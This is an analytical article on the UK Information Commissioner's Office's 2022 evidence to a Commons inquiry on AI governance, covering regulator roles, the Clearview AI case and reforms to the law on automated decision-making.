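# The Information Commissioner's Office's written evidence to the Commons inquiry on the governance of AI

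## What was the inquiry, and why did the data protection regulator give evidence?

In December 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's regulator for data protection and freedom of information, sent written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence. In the eleven-page document, *The Information Commissioner Office’s response to the House of Commons*, the ICO argued that data protection law already regulated much of AI, advised against new oversight bodies, and asked for stronger safeguards where a person and a machine reach a decision together. The inquiry ran until May 2024, and the ICO wrote near its start, when the government's policy on AI regulation was still a draft.

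### The committee and its call for evidence

Each government department has a Commons select committee, a group of up to 11 MPs who examine its spending, policies and administration, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Members come from several parties, and ministers cannot be members. The Science and Technology Committee ran this inquiry. It became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government created a department of that name.

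A committee usually begins an inquiry with a call for evidence, in which it lists questions and invites anyone to answer them in writing. These answers are the written evidence. The House of Commons tells contributors in its *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) that they need not answer every question, and asks them to say what they would like the government or others to do. Members draw on the submissions when they question witnesses in person and write their conclusions.

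At the end of an inquiry, the committee usually publishes a report with recommendations. The House of Commons says a committee "can't require anyone to act", though the government is supposed to reply within two months. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that recommendations can also go to other bodies, including regulators. Committees have a formal power to summon people and papers, but it does not extend to ministers, and committees have few means of enforcing it. The ICO therefore had to convince the committee, which then had to convince the government.

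The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022 to examine the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the government's proposals, according to its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Its initial concerns were biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions. It set a deadline of 25 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The file on the ICO's own page, *UK Parliament consultation* (2022), has 2 December 2022 in its name, a week after the deadline. The committee still accepted the evidence and published it as GAI0112. By the time of the interim report, it had published more than 100 submissions and heard 24 people in person.

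The ICO arranged its answers under nine questions:

1. How effective is the current governance of AI in the UK?
2. What are the strengths and weaknesses of current arrangements, including for research?
3. What would make the use of AI more transparent and explainable to the public?
4. How should decisions involving AI be reviewed and scrutinised, in the public and private sectors?
5. Are the current options for challenging the use of AI adequate?
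6. How should AI be regulated, and by which body or bodies?
7. Is the legal framework fit for purpose, especially where AI is used to make decisions?
8. Is more legislation needed, or better guidance?
9. What can the UK learn from other countries?

Little of this mentions data protection, but the ICO answered all nine questions. Questions 6 and 8 are about the design of the whole regulatory system, and a regulator with a limited remit could have skipped them.

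### The ICO's remit

In 2022 the law gave the regulator's powers to a single office-holder, the Information Commissioner, who was supported by the ICO. The Commissioner promoted and enforced several laws. The most important for AI are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on the use of personal data, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements it. The others include the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 and two laws on public access to information, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. (The submission mistakenly calls the 2003 regulations the "Environmental Communications Regulations", but the ICO's *The Information Commissioner’s response to the Government’s AI White Paper* (2023) gives the correct name.) The Commissioner was independent of government and could issue guidance, audit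 organisations, investigate complaints and fine those that broke the law.

None of these laws was written for AI. An AI system comes under the ICO when it involves personal data, which the ICO defined for the committee as information that relates to an identified or identifiable individual. Examples include a name, a photograph of a face, or a customer number that can be traced to someone. The law applies whenever an organisation processes such data while designing, training, testing or using a system. The government likewise wrote in July 2022 that data protection law covers the use of personal data to develop AI as well as decisions that AI makes.

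Recruitment, which the ICO listed among its areas of focus, is an example. Suppose a developer trains a system on the records of past job applicants and sells it to an employer, who uses it to rank new ones. The law applies to both the training and the ranking because both use information about identifiable people, even though they involve different applicants. In its evidence, the ICO raised the case of an organisation that trains a model on one group's data and deploys it on another.

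The ICO gives climate modelling and non-human genetic research as examples of AI outside its remit. A model that uses only temperatures and ocean currents processes no data about identifiable people, and neither does a system that uses only aggregate figures. The boundary depends on the data a system uses, not on how dangerous the system is. Software that ran a chemical plant badly could kill people, but data protection law would not apply if the software processed no personal data.

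The ICO could claim to cover AI in general only if most of the AI that matters uses personal data. It told the committee that the uses "with greatest salience for public policy" typically do, but offered no figures. Its examples (welfare, targeted advertising, recruitment, higher education) are persuasive for the committee's initial worries about bias and unexplained decisions about people, but less so for harms that do not begin with a decision about somebody.

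The ICO said it took part because AI was one of its strategic priorities and it wished to support Parliament in examining the government's plans. It had already given evidence to a House of Lords committee on new technologies in the justice system in 2021, and had commented on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's proposed legal framework. It also had a stake in the outcome, because the government was deciding how to divide responsibility for AI among regulators, and a bill to amend data protection law had been before Parliament since July. The evidence is both expert testimony from a body with years of experience in the field and a regulator's case for its own place in the new arrangements.

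The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role, responsibilities and powers but a board that takes decisions collectively, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The change comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which abolished the office of Information Commissioner and made references to the Commissioner in UK law mean the Commission, according to the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025).

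### The government's plan for AI

When the ICO wrote its evidence, the government's plan was set out in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, a policy paper of 18 July 2022 from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Under this sector-regulator model, existing regulators would apply a common set of principles "within their sectors and domains". The department did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. It reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on where people use it, and that the regulator of a given field knows that field best. It thought a central list of risks would go out of date and would treat similar systems alike even where the stakes were quite different.

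The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledged weaknesses in the existing regulation. No UK law had been written specifically to regulate AI, and a patchwork of older laws covered it only in part. Businesses found it hard to tell which rules applied to them. Several regulators might oversee the same system for the same purpose, while some risks might not be covered by any regulator. Regulators also had different powers. The ICO could fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine one for breaking equality law.

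The department proposed six draft principles. AI should be safe; technically secure and working as designed; suitably transparent and explainable; and fair. A legal person should be responsible for it, and people should be able to contest its results. Regulators would decide what each principle meant in their own field, and would try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter. The principles would have no statutory force at first, although the department did not rule out legislation later.

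The department looked to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to coordinate regulators. The forum brings together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. It has no law of its own to enforce. By the end of 2022 it had published discussion papers on the benefits and harms of algorithms and on how to audit them. The ICO was a founding member and also chaired a looser working group of 27 regulators on AI.

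The government had promised a fuller White Paper, a formal statement of policy, for late 2022. It came out on 29 March 2023, almost four months after the ICO's evidence, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The model survived intact. The six principles became five, mainly because the two on safety and security merged:

- safety, which now took in security and robustness
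- transparency and explainability, as far as the context calls for them
- fairness
- accountability, with proper governance of AI systems
- ways for people to contest a result and get redress

These principles were also non-statutory, so no law obliged regulators to follow them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, unless the framework worked well enough without one. It promised central support from within government, such as monitoring risks across the economy, and again ruled out a new AI regulator. In later guidance to regulators, the UK government described the principles as voluntary and let regulators decide how to take account of them.

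The context for the ICO's evidence is therefore the July 2022 paper, not the White Paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, days before the date on the ICO's file, and the submission mentions neither ChatGPT nor language models. The government's July paper had discussed language models and raised the question of how to protect people's existing rights when developers train them on text from the web, but few people outside the field were thinking about the technology yet. By the time the ICO replied to the White Paper in 2023, it had published advice for developers and users of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

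### A regulator without a sector

The ICO described itself to the committee as a "horizontal regulator". The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms and Ofcom supervises communications, but data protection law applies to banks, hospitals, schools and police forces whenever they handle personal data. A plan that assigns each sector to its own regulator has no obvious place for the ICO, which works across all of them.

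One of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's case studies describes a hypothetical start-up with a language-model platform for customer service, which hopes to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. With each move, the company would face another sector regulator with its own interpretation of the principles. Data protection law would apply throughout, and the ICO would be involved at every stage, because a service that advises customers will nearly always process information about them.

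The misfit was only partial. The government's phrase was "sectors and domains", and a kind of data could arguably count as a domain. The department also named the ICO first among the regulators it planned to work with. The difficulty was how two sets of rules would fit together, since nobody proposed to remove AI from the ICO's remit.

Fairness is the clearest case. Under the model, each regulator would decide what fairness meant in its own field and whether it was relevant. But fairness is already a principle of the UK GDPR, binding on every organisation that processes personal data, and the ICO could not suspend it because a sector regulator had reached a different view. Transparency, accountability and security are also statutory principles of data protection. The ICO told the committee that it could already enforce many of the government's proposed principles in some form, and that the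 "interplay" between the two sets would be crucial. Its reply to the White Paper was firmer, asking for all regulators to interpret the new principles in a way compatible with data protection law. This was a considerable request because, wherever a system used personal data, that law would in effect limit how other regulators could read principles that were meant to be theirs to interpret.

Guidance that covers the whole economy is of limited use to a business that wants to know how the rules apply to its own product, and the White Paper encouraged regulators to be specific. A sector regulator writes for one industry, but regulators that cover the whole economy, such as the ICO, would have to produce separate material for many, in coordination with the regulator of each. Because of the cost, the ICO asked the government to discuss funding.

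## Who did the ICO say should regulate AI, and with what law?

The ICO wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, with itself in a leading role. It argued for this mainly in its answers to questions 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9, starting from the claim that most AI systems that affect people use personal data. That claim is fairly strong, but the ICO's conclusions about existing law, new bodies and new legislation need more support than it gave them.

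### The case for existing law

The ICO wrote in paragraph 37 that most AI systems affecting individuals would need personal data for development or deployment, "so AI is already regulated to a substantial degree". In paragraph 12 it added that many of the risks were not new. An organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must already carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. Discrimination comes under the law's fairness principle, which forbids uses of data that have unjustified adverse effects on people. The ICO also relied on Recital 71 of the UK GDPR, one of the explanatory notes to the articles, though it conceded in a footnote that recitals are not binding on their own.

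The spread of language models has strengthened the factual claim. Developers train AI models on large amounts of data, and a substantial part of it is often personal, according to the ICO's *Our response to UK Government's consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence*. The ICO can therefore regulate many such models before anyone uses them to make decisions.

But a system can fall within the ICO's remit while the harm it causes does not. Data protection law can make a developer justify collecting web pages that contain people's names. It offers little help if the model then writes a false news story about an invented event, because the story contains no information about a real person. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a February 2026 hearing before MPs and peers, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that Ofcom had no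 power over legal misinformation, except where it harms children. Breeze knew of no UK organisation that had such a power.

The ICO's advice on new bodies and new legislation was about the whole system, including AI outside its remit, but it offered the committee no evidence about that AI. It did not claim to cover everything. It confined its answers in paragraph 10 to the overlap between AI governance and its own remit, and the phrase "to a substantial degree" leaves room for other laws and regulators.

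Even where data protection law applies, it may not prevent the harm. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a tax authority scheme to find people who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of cases, the people had not permanently left. Some might have come home overland from the Republic of Ireland, which the data would have missed. Travel and benefit records are personal data, yet Stephenson gave social security as an example of a "less well regulated" area.

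### Coordination without new bodies

Asked about strengths and weaknesses, the ICO agreed with the government that the UK had a "world leading regulatory regime", but named one weakness, the need for digital regulators to coordinate more closely on AI. It said in paragraph 18 that the DRCF was helping to meet this need through its papers on algorithms and its work to help innovators bring products to market. In paragraph 19 it recommended "against the introduction of further entities". There were already many regulators, technical bodies and advisory bodies, and it thought more could make governance less efficient and burden developers.

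The ICO gave no example of a new body having had this effect. Complexity can also be a reason to merge bodies or move their functions to a single one, but the ICO did not discuss this. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators had remits relating to AI, while the DRCF, the forum the ICO relied on, had four members. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that four was "about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. The equality regulator is not a member, although it has worked with the forum on a one-off project about fairness in AI.

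At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines. Privacy and human rights law also apply to the drug industry, but no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. She asked whether any of the three regulators present could refuse approval for a new AI product, and none could. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, said that organisations must consult it about higher-risk processing, but that it had "no veto as such". Coordination can help regulators use their existing powers consistently, but it cannot give them the power to refuse approval.

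The best argument for the ICO's position is that a new regulator would not remove the overlaps. Data protection law would still apply to any system that used personal data, which would leave many companies with one more regulator to deal with. A central body would also need the expertise of the sector regulators, and Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it in the fields it regulates. This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, but it is less convincing against a body with a narrow job that nobody else does, such as testing the most capable models before release.

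The ICO was also judging a system in which it had a stake. In paragraph 11 it called its own role "central and effective", and supported this by listing activities such as guidance, complaints, audits and investigations. It did not say how many audits it had done or whether they had changed anything. But a regulator knows its cases better than almost anyone, and the ICO volunteered that the existing system was poorly coordinated and gave people no right to challenge partly automated decisions. Organisations can also appeal against its penalties, so tribunals independently check some of its work.

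In its answer on other countries (paragraphs 44 and 45), the ICO mostly described its own international work, but it noted that several European data protection authorities were preparing for a wider remit under the EU's AI Act. It made no recommendation on this basis. Still, the example suggests that data protection regulators could take on more of the work instead of a new AI regulator, an arrangement that would have suited the ICO.

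### Guidance before legislation

In paragraph 42 the ICO wrote that most of the AI uses it had dealt with raised problems in interpreting existing law "rather than specific legislative gaps". It therefore recommended monitoring, up-to-date guidance and cooperation between regulators "in the first instance".

The way cases reach the ICO weakens this evidence. People complain to it about the use of their data, and organisations ask it for advice when they plan to process personal data. A harm that involves no personal data goes to another regulator or to none. Since data protection law covers nearly everything in the ICO's caseload, those cases would probably raise mostly questions of interpretation even if there were large gaps elsewhere.

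Some problems within the remit will not show up either. The ICO's later *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* described the large-scale copying of web pages as "invisible processing". People who do not know that a developer has their data cannot exercise their rights over it and are unlikely to complain.

The best reply to this is that the ICO hedged its claim. It referred to "most" cases and to its own experience, and in paragraph 43 it accepted that regulation should be open to review once evidence "proves gaps do exist". It also had information from its foresight team, which had just reported on emotion recognition technology, and from chairing the working group of 27 regulators. Still, waiting for proof of gaps before reviewing regulation makes sense only if someone is looking for them.

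Three months earlier, the ICO had asked for such a search. In *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper* (September 2022), it told the government that "[d]etailed analysis is needed" of the laws behind the proposed principles and of "any important gaps or overlaps between regulators". That analysis could have tested the claim in paragraph 42, but the ICO did not repeat the request to the committee.

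### Clearview AI and NHS Scotland

Guidance depends on organisations believing that the regulator will act if they ignore it. The ICO cited two cases in paragraph 6 of its evidence to show that it had acted on AI.

One was against Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the public internet. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the company's software converts each face into numbers that describe its features and stores the face in a database of tens of billions of images. Clients in national security and law enforcement upload a photograph and receive images of similar faces, with related information.

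In November 2021 the ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million (Privacy International, *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine*, 2021). The final fine, in May 2022, was £7.5 million, and the ICO also ordered the company to delete its UK data. A footnote in the ICO's December 2022 evidence still linked to the provisional announcement, so an MP who followed it would have found a figure more than twice the final fine.

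Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the tribunal found the company's activities to be within the law's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers.

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal and won in October 2025. The judges held that the law's phrase "behavioural monitoring" could include automatically collecting and sorting images for later use, even with no human watching. They also held that the law could reach a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients. Clearview's work for foreign police and government agencies did not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The judges sent the case back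 to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The respondent is now the Information Commission, the ICO's successor (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*). The court has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether its services to foreign states fall outside the UK GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

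The Clearview case partly supports the ICO's argument, because the Upper Tribunal could apply general data protection law to facial recognition without Parliament passing a law specific to it. But more than four years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke data protection law. The case also makes it harder to separate problems of interpretation from gaps in the law, as the ICO does. For two years, the ruling in force was that the ICO could not act against Clearview. If the Court of Appeal agrees with the company, only the Supreme Court or Parliament can change that.

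In the other case, the ICO reprimanded the Scottish Government and NHS National Services Scotland in February 2022 over the NHS Scotland COVID Status app. A reprimand is a written notice with no fine or legal force. The ICO's headline was about the need to be upfront with people about how the app used their details. The ICO presented this as action on the risks of AI, but it did not tell the committee what AI the app used, and poor transparency about personal details would be a failing in any app.

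### The dispute over enforcement

In November 2025 a group of campaign organisations, academics and lawyers asked the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, to open an inquiry into the ICO. Their letter, which the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published as *Information Commissioner’s performance* (2025), alleged a "collapse in enforcement activity". The immediate cause was the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a data breach that affected 19,000 Afghans whom the ministry was relocating.

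The signatories blamed a policy under which the ICO prefers engagement and public reprimands to fines when a public body breaks the law. According to the ICO's review, the average number of reported breaches rose by 11% after it adopted the policy. Complaints against public sector organisations rose by 8%, and by 21% in the justice sector. The signatories said private companies were also facing less action, citing sharp drops in investigations, fines, enforcement notices and reprimands in the ICO's 2024/25 annual report.

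The rise in breaches and complaints is weak evidence that the policy failed, because organisations may have become better at reporting breaches and people more willing to complain. The fall in formal action is harder to dismiss because it reflects the ICO's own decisions. None of these figures is specifically about AI, but they matter here because the ICO had argued that existing law was enough, which can be true only if organisations expect someone to enforce it.

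Most of the ICO's defence predates the letter. In its September 2022 response to the policy paper, the ICO told the government that it favoured a "light-touch" approach, with guidance for well-intentioned organisations and penalties for repeat offenders and bad actors. On that view, it issues fewer fines by choice. Commissioner John Edwards answered questions at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing on 21 October 2025, *Information and data security across government* (2025), and the signatories were dissatisfied with his defence of the Afghan decision. In a follow-up letter on 4 November, the ICO (2025) told Onwurah that it dealt with tens of thousands of data protection issues a year.

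The ICO still imposes large fines. In August 2026 TikTok lost an appeal against a £12.7 million fine for illegally processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Reddit has since withdrawn its appeal against a £14.47 million fine for failing to protect children's data (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Both cases show that the ICO can win against large technology companies, but they were about children's data, not AI.

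### How the ICO's position changed

The ICO's claim about personal data became more cautious over several months. In September 2022 it believed that the AI uses most important to public policy "will be in fact, powered by personal data". In December it told the committee that they "typically" were, and in its 2023 reply to the AI White Paper it wrote "often". The ICO did not explain the changes, which may only reflect drafting, but "often" gives weaker support to the claim that existing law covers most of the field.

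The ICO continued to support existing regulators. It welcomed the White Paper's plan for a central government function to bring regulators together, but insisted that regulators must write the guidance, because businesses want to know that following it will reduce their risk of enforcement. The government could not promise that on behalf of an independent regulator. The White Paper also expected regulators to consider whether organisations should have to justify significant AI decisions to the people affected. The ICO replied that such a justification was already compulsory where Article 22, the UK GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, applied.

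The ICO asked for funding in its reply to the White Paper, which it had not done in its September 2022 response or its evidence to the committee. In 2025 the government raised the fee that organisations pay towards data protection regulation, as a minister explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the ICO "can always use more to do more", but worked within its budget. Other regulators were worse off. Stephenson said the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. The sector-regulator model depends on such bodies too, so better funding for the ICO solves only part of the problem.

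Malcolm also welcomed the ICO's new powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. The reports could help the ICO examine how a company builds and tests its models. In 2022, before it had these powers, the ICO called the legal framework fit for purpose and asked only for better safeguards on partly automated decisions.

Malcolm offered no opinion at the hearing on whether there should be a single AI regulator, even though the ICO had opposed further bodies in 2022 and the chair said that the Joint Committee was interested in the idea. Malcolm said that the principles of data protection had "stood the test of time", but that new technology "undoubtedly" exposed gaps and tensions. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot delete it from a trained model and may have to block or filter the output instead.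 The law also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, but a model trained on less data may be more biased. Malcolm thought regulators could work through some of these problems with organisations, but that others were for the government. Malcolm also accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products.

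## What did the ICO say about automated decisions and the right to challenge them?

The ICO suggested only one improvement to the law, which was more safeguards for partly automated decisions (paragraph 41). A person makes these decisions with the help of a machine's classification or prediction. In 2022 people had special rights over a decision only if a machine had made it alone. The ICO explained the problem in its answers to questions 3, 4, 5 and 7, on transparency, scrutiny, challenge and the legal framework. Parliament has since rewritten the law on automated decisions without making the change the ICO wanted.

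### Article 22 in 2022

As it stood in June 2022, Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that were "based solely on automated processing" and had a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

The ICO's October 2022 guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling*, gives examples of legal and similarly significant effects. A decision on housing benefit has a legal effect because it settles what someone is entitled to by law. The automatic refusal of an online credit application has a similarly significant effect. Television recommendations are unlikely to have either effect.

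The ICO took "solely" automated to mean that no human influenced the outcome. Merely applying the machine's decision did not count as influence, because human involvement had to be "active and not just a token gesture". A decision was solely automated if a system set a factory worker's pay for each shift from productivity data, but not if a clocking-in system flagged an employee as often late and a manager reviewed the data before issuing a warning.

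An organisation could let a machine decide alone under three exceptions: the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, domestic law required or authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people could still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the safeguards were in section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated decision-making authorised by law*. Stricter conditions applied to sensitive information such as health data.

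The ICO described Article 22 to the committee as a prohibition with limited exceptions, although it was worded as a right. An organisation must obey a prohibition even if nobody complains, whereas a right to challenge a decision helps only the people who know about it and use it.

### The gap for partly automated decisions

In paragraphs 31 and 32 the ICO pointed out that people could not use Article 22 to contest a decision or ask for human review if a human was already partly responsible for it. It said "many" decisions with significant and legal effects were of this kind, but gave no figures or examples.

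The ICO had first proposed a remedy in October 2021, in its *Response to DCMS consultation “Data: a new direction”* (2021). The government was then considering a taskforce's suggestion to abolish the right to human review of automated decisions. Elizabeth Denham, then the Commissioner, called the government's Article 22 proposals a "step backwards", according to HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021). The ICO wanted the government to consider instead extending Article 22 to decisions that a human makes but that are "significantly shaped by AI or other automated systems".

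The case for this is strong. A refused loan does the same damage whether or not an employee reviewed the decision first, and a law that covers only fully automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. But the gap was narrower than paragraph 31 implies. Under the ICO's own guidance, Article 22 still applied if an official approved every recommendation without reading it. The article did not cover decisions in which a person had a real say but the machine still had a lot of influence.

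People affected by a decision can rarely tell these cases apart. A claimant who receives a letter with an official's name on it cannot know whether the official spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. If the same rights applied in both cases, nobody would have to prove how much attention the official had paid. This may be the best argument for the ICO's proposal, although the ICO did not make it to the committee.

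The ICO left two practical problems open. It did not say how much influence a machine must have on a decision before the rights apply. For example, the manager who issued the lateness warning relied on an automated system, but it is unclear whether the employee could have demanded a review. The other problem is cost, since a partly automated decision would need a second human review, presumably by someone new. In 2021 the ICO acknowledged that organisations would need guidance on reviewing decisions at scale and that the depth of a review would probably have to depend on the risk, but it did not mention this to the committee.

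### Meaningful human review

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. In paragraph 33 the ICO gave three conditions for a meaningful review:

- Reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely.
- They must have a real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.
- They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, looking at all the input data and at other relevant factors.

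The ICO had put the same conditions to a House of Lords committee in its *Response to the call for evidence by the House of Lords*, and it thanked that committee for adopting them. The conditions are sensible, but they describe how a reviewer should think and behave, which is hard for an outsider to check. A reviewer may also have the authority to overrule a system without knowing enough about it to see when it is wrong. The ICO recognised this in 2021, when it wrote that reviewers need "the information and skills" to scrutinise how a decision came about.

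### Transparency and the burden of oversight

In paragraph 34 the ICO also listed what people might need to know about a system before they can challenge its decisions: who collected the data, which data the developer used for training, which features the system prioritised, and how human review affects the result. It said organisations should plan for this from the design stage, rather than after harm or public concern arises, and should consult the people a high-risk system could affect while developing it.

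The ICO argued against putting "the onus of oversight on the public itself" (paragraph 25), because people could not be expected to understand the nuances of how AI is developed and used. It favoured general standards that would let the public see which systems are in use, where, how, and with what safeguards.

The ICO made a weaker recommendation than this reasoning supports. It welcomed the government's Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a voluntary scheme for publishing details of algorithmic tools, and had joined the pilot with a tool that sorts the ICO's emails. The scheme does little for someone whose council has chosen not to take part. The ICO also mentioned "additional measures" to make AI systems visible but named none. A year earlier, it had supported compulsory reporting on the use of algorithms in decisions by public authorities, government departments and their contractors.

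### From a prohibition to a right to safeguards

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would have changed Article 22 in a different way. In paragraphs 9 and 14, the ICO supported the government's aim of reframing the article "as a right to specific safeguards" instead of a general prohibition. In paragraph 30, it said the bill would "helpfully" clarify people's rights.

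The ICO was therefore asking for less restriction on fully automated decisions and more protection for people subject to partly automated ones. These positions are compatible, because an organisation can be allowed to use a machine and still have to give people safeguards against the result. Relaxing the prohibition may even make it easier to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions. A general prohibition on such decisions would be absurd, because it would catch a doctor who consults a risk score, but a right to have them reviewed is workable.

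The reform is harder to reconcile with paragraph 25. Without the prohibition, the people affected must do more to catch bad decisions, which means finding out about a decision, understanding it and objecting. The ICO had said that the public should not carry this burden. In paragraph 36 it promised to monitor how many people used their rights and how well the rights worked, but monitoring does not replace a rule that an organisation must satisfy before it starts using a system. The ICO also supported the bill without making the extension a condition, so the government had no need to concede anything.

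Public Law Project's *Data the wrong direction* (2021) criticised the government's earlier ideas, raising serious concerns about discrimination and opposing the removal of Article 22. The ICO also opposed removing it. This objection applies less to a reform that keeps human review, but it still applies in part because the reform would remove Article 22's general protection against solely automated decisions.

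### The two bills and the present law

The government withdrew its first bill and brought in an amended version in 2023. In Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2023), the Labour MP Stephanie Peacock asked Commissioner John Edwards whether the ICO could interpret the bill's phrase "meaningful human involvement". Edwards said it could, but agreed that the phrase was "capable of numerous different interpretations" and that the ICO would have to clarify it in guidance. The bill fell in 2024 because Parliament had not passed it before the general election.

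The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* revived the reform. Section 80 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The test of whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect remains.

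An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most significant decisions by solely automated means, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. Article 22B keeps restrictions on decisions that use special category data, such as health information. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved public-interest purposes. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions it has made about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

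Parliament adopted the reform the ICO had supported but not the extension it had proposed. Article 22C applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so people subject to partly automated decisions gained none of these rights.

Ministers could still extend the protection without another Act. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could decide that officials who follow a certain kind of score are not meaningfully involved, which would give people the Article 22C rights. But a minister could also use the power to take decisions out of the safeguards.

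### An invented example

Suppose a council uses software to assess claims for housing support. The software gives each claim a risk score based on the claimant's address, payment history and past claims. It wrongly matches one claimant to a former tenant at the same address who owed rent, and gives the claim a high score. No health data is involved.

In the first version, the software refuses the claim by itself. In the second, an official sees the score and refuses the claim, and the claimant's rights depend on what the official did.

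| Who refuses the claim | Law in 2022 | ICO's position in 2022 | Law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Unlawful unless an exception applies; if one does, the claimant can contest the refusal and ask for human review | Lawful with safeguards; the claimant can contest the refusal and ask for human review | Lawful with safeguards; the claimant must receive information and can make representations, contest the refusal and obtain human intervention |
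| An official who follows the score without reading the file | Same as software alone | Same as software alone | Same as software alone |
| An official who properly reviews the file and follows the score | No right to contest or review under Article 22 | Right to contest the refusal and ask for human review | No such rights under Articles 22A to 22D |

The 2025 Act's move away from a prohibition makes less difference to this claimant than it may seem, because in 2022 the council could probably have used the exception for decisions authorised by law. The change matters more to a private employer that wants to use software to reject job applicants, which previously needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify doing so.

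In every version, the claimant can also ask for a copy of their data, complain to the data protection regulator and use the ordinary appeal process for benefits. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology body, points out that automated decisions must also comply with the general data protection principles and with equality and administrative law. But none of this guarantees that someone will review the score, and the claimant may never learn that they were scored.

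### The draft guidance and the code of practice

The boundary between the last two rows of the table now depends largely on how the regulator interprets "meaningful". The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. In the draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it sets five criteria for the person involved. They should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
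- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. They must also act before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did. Designing the system does not count as involvement.

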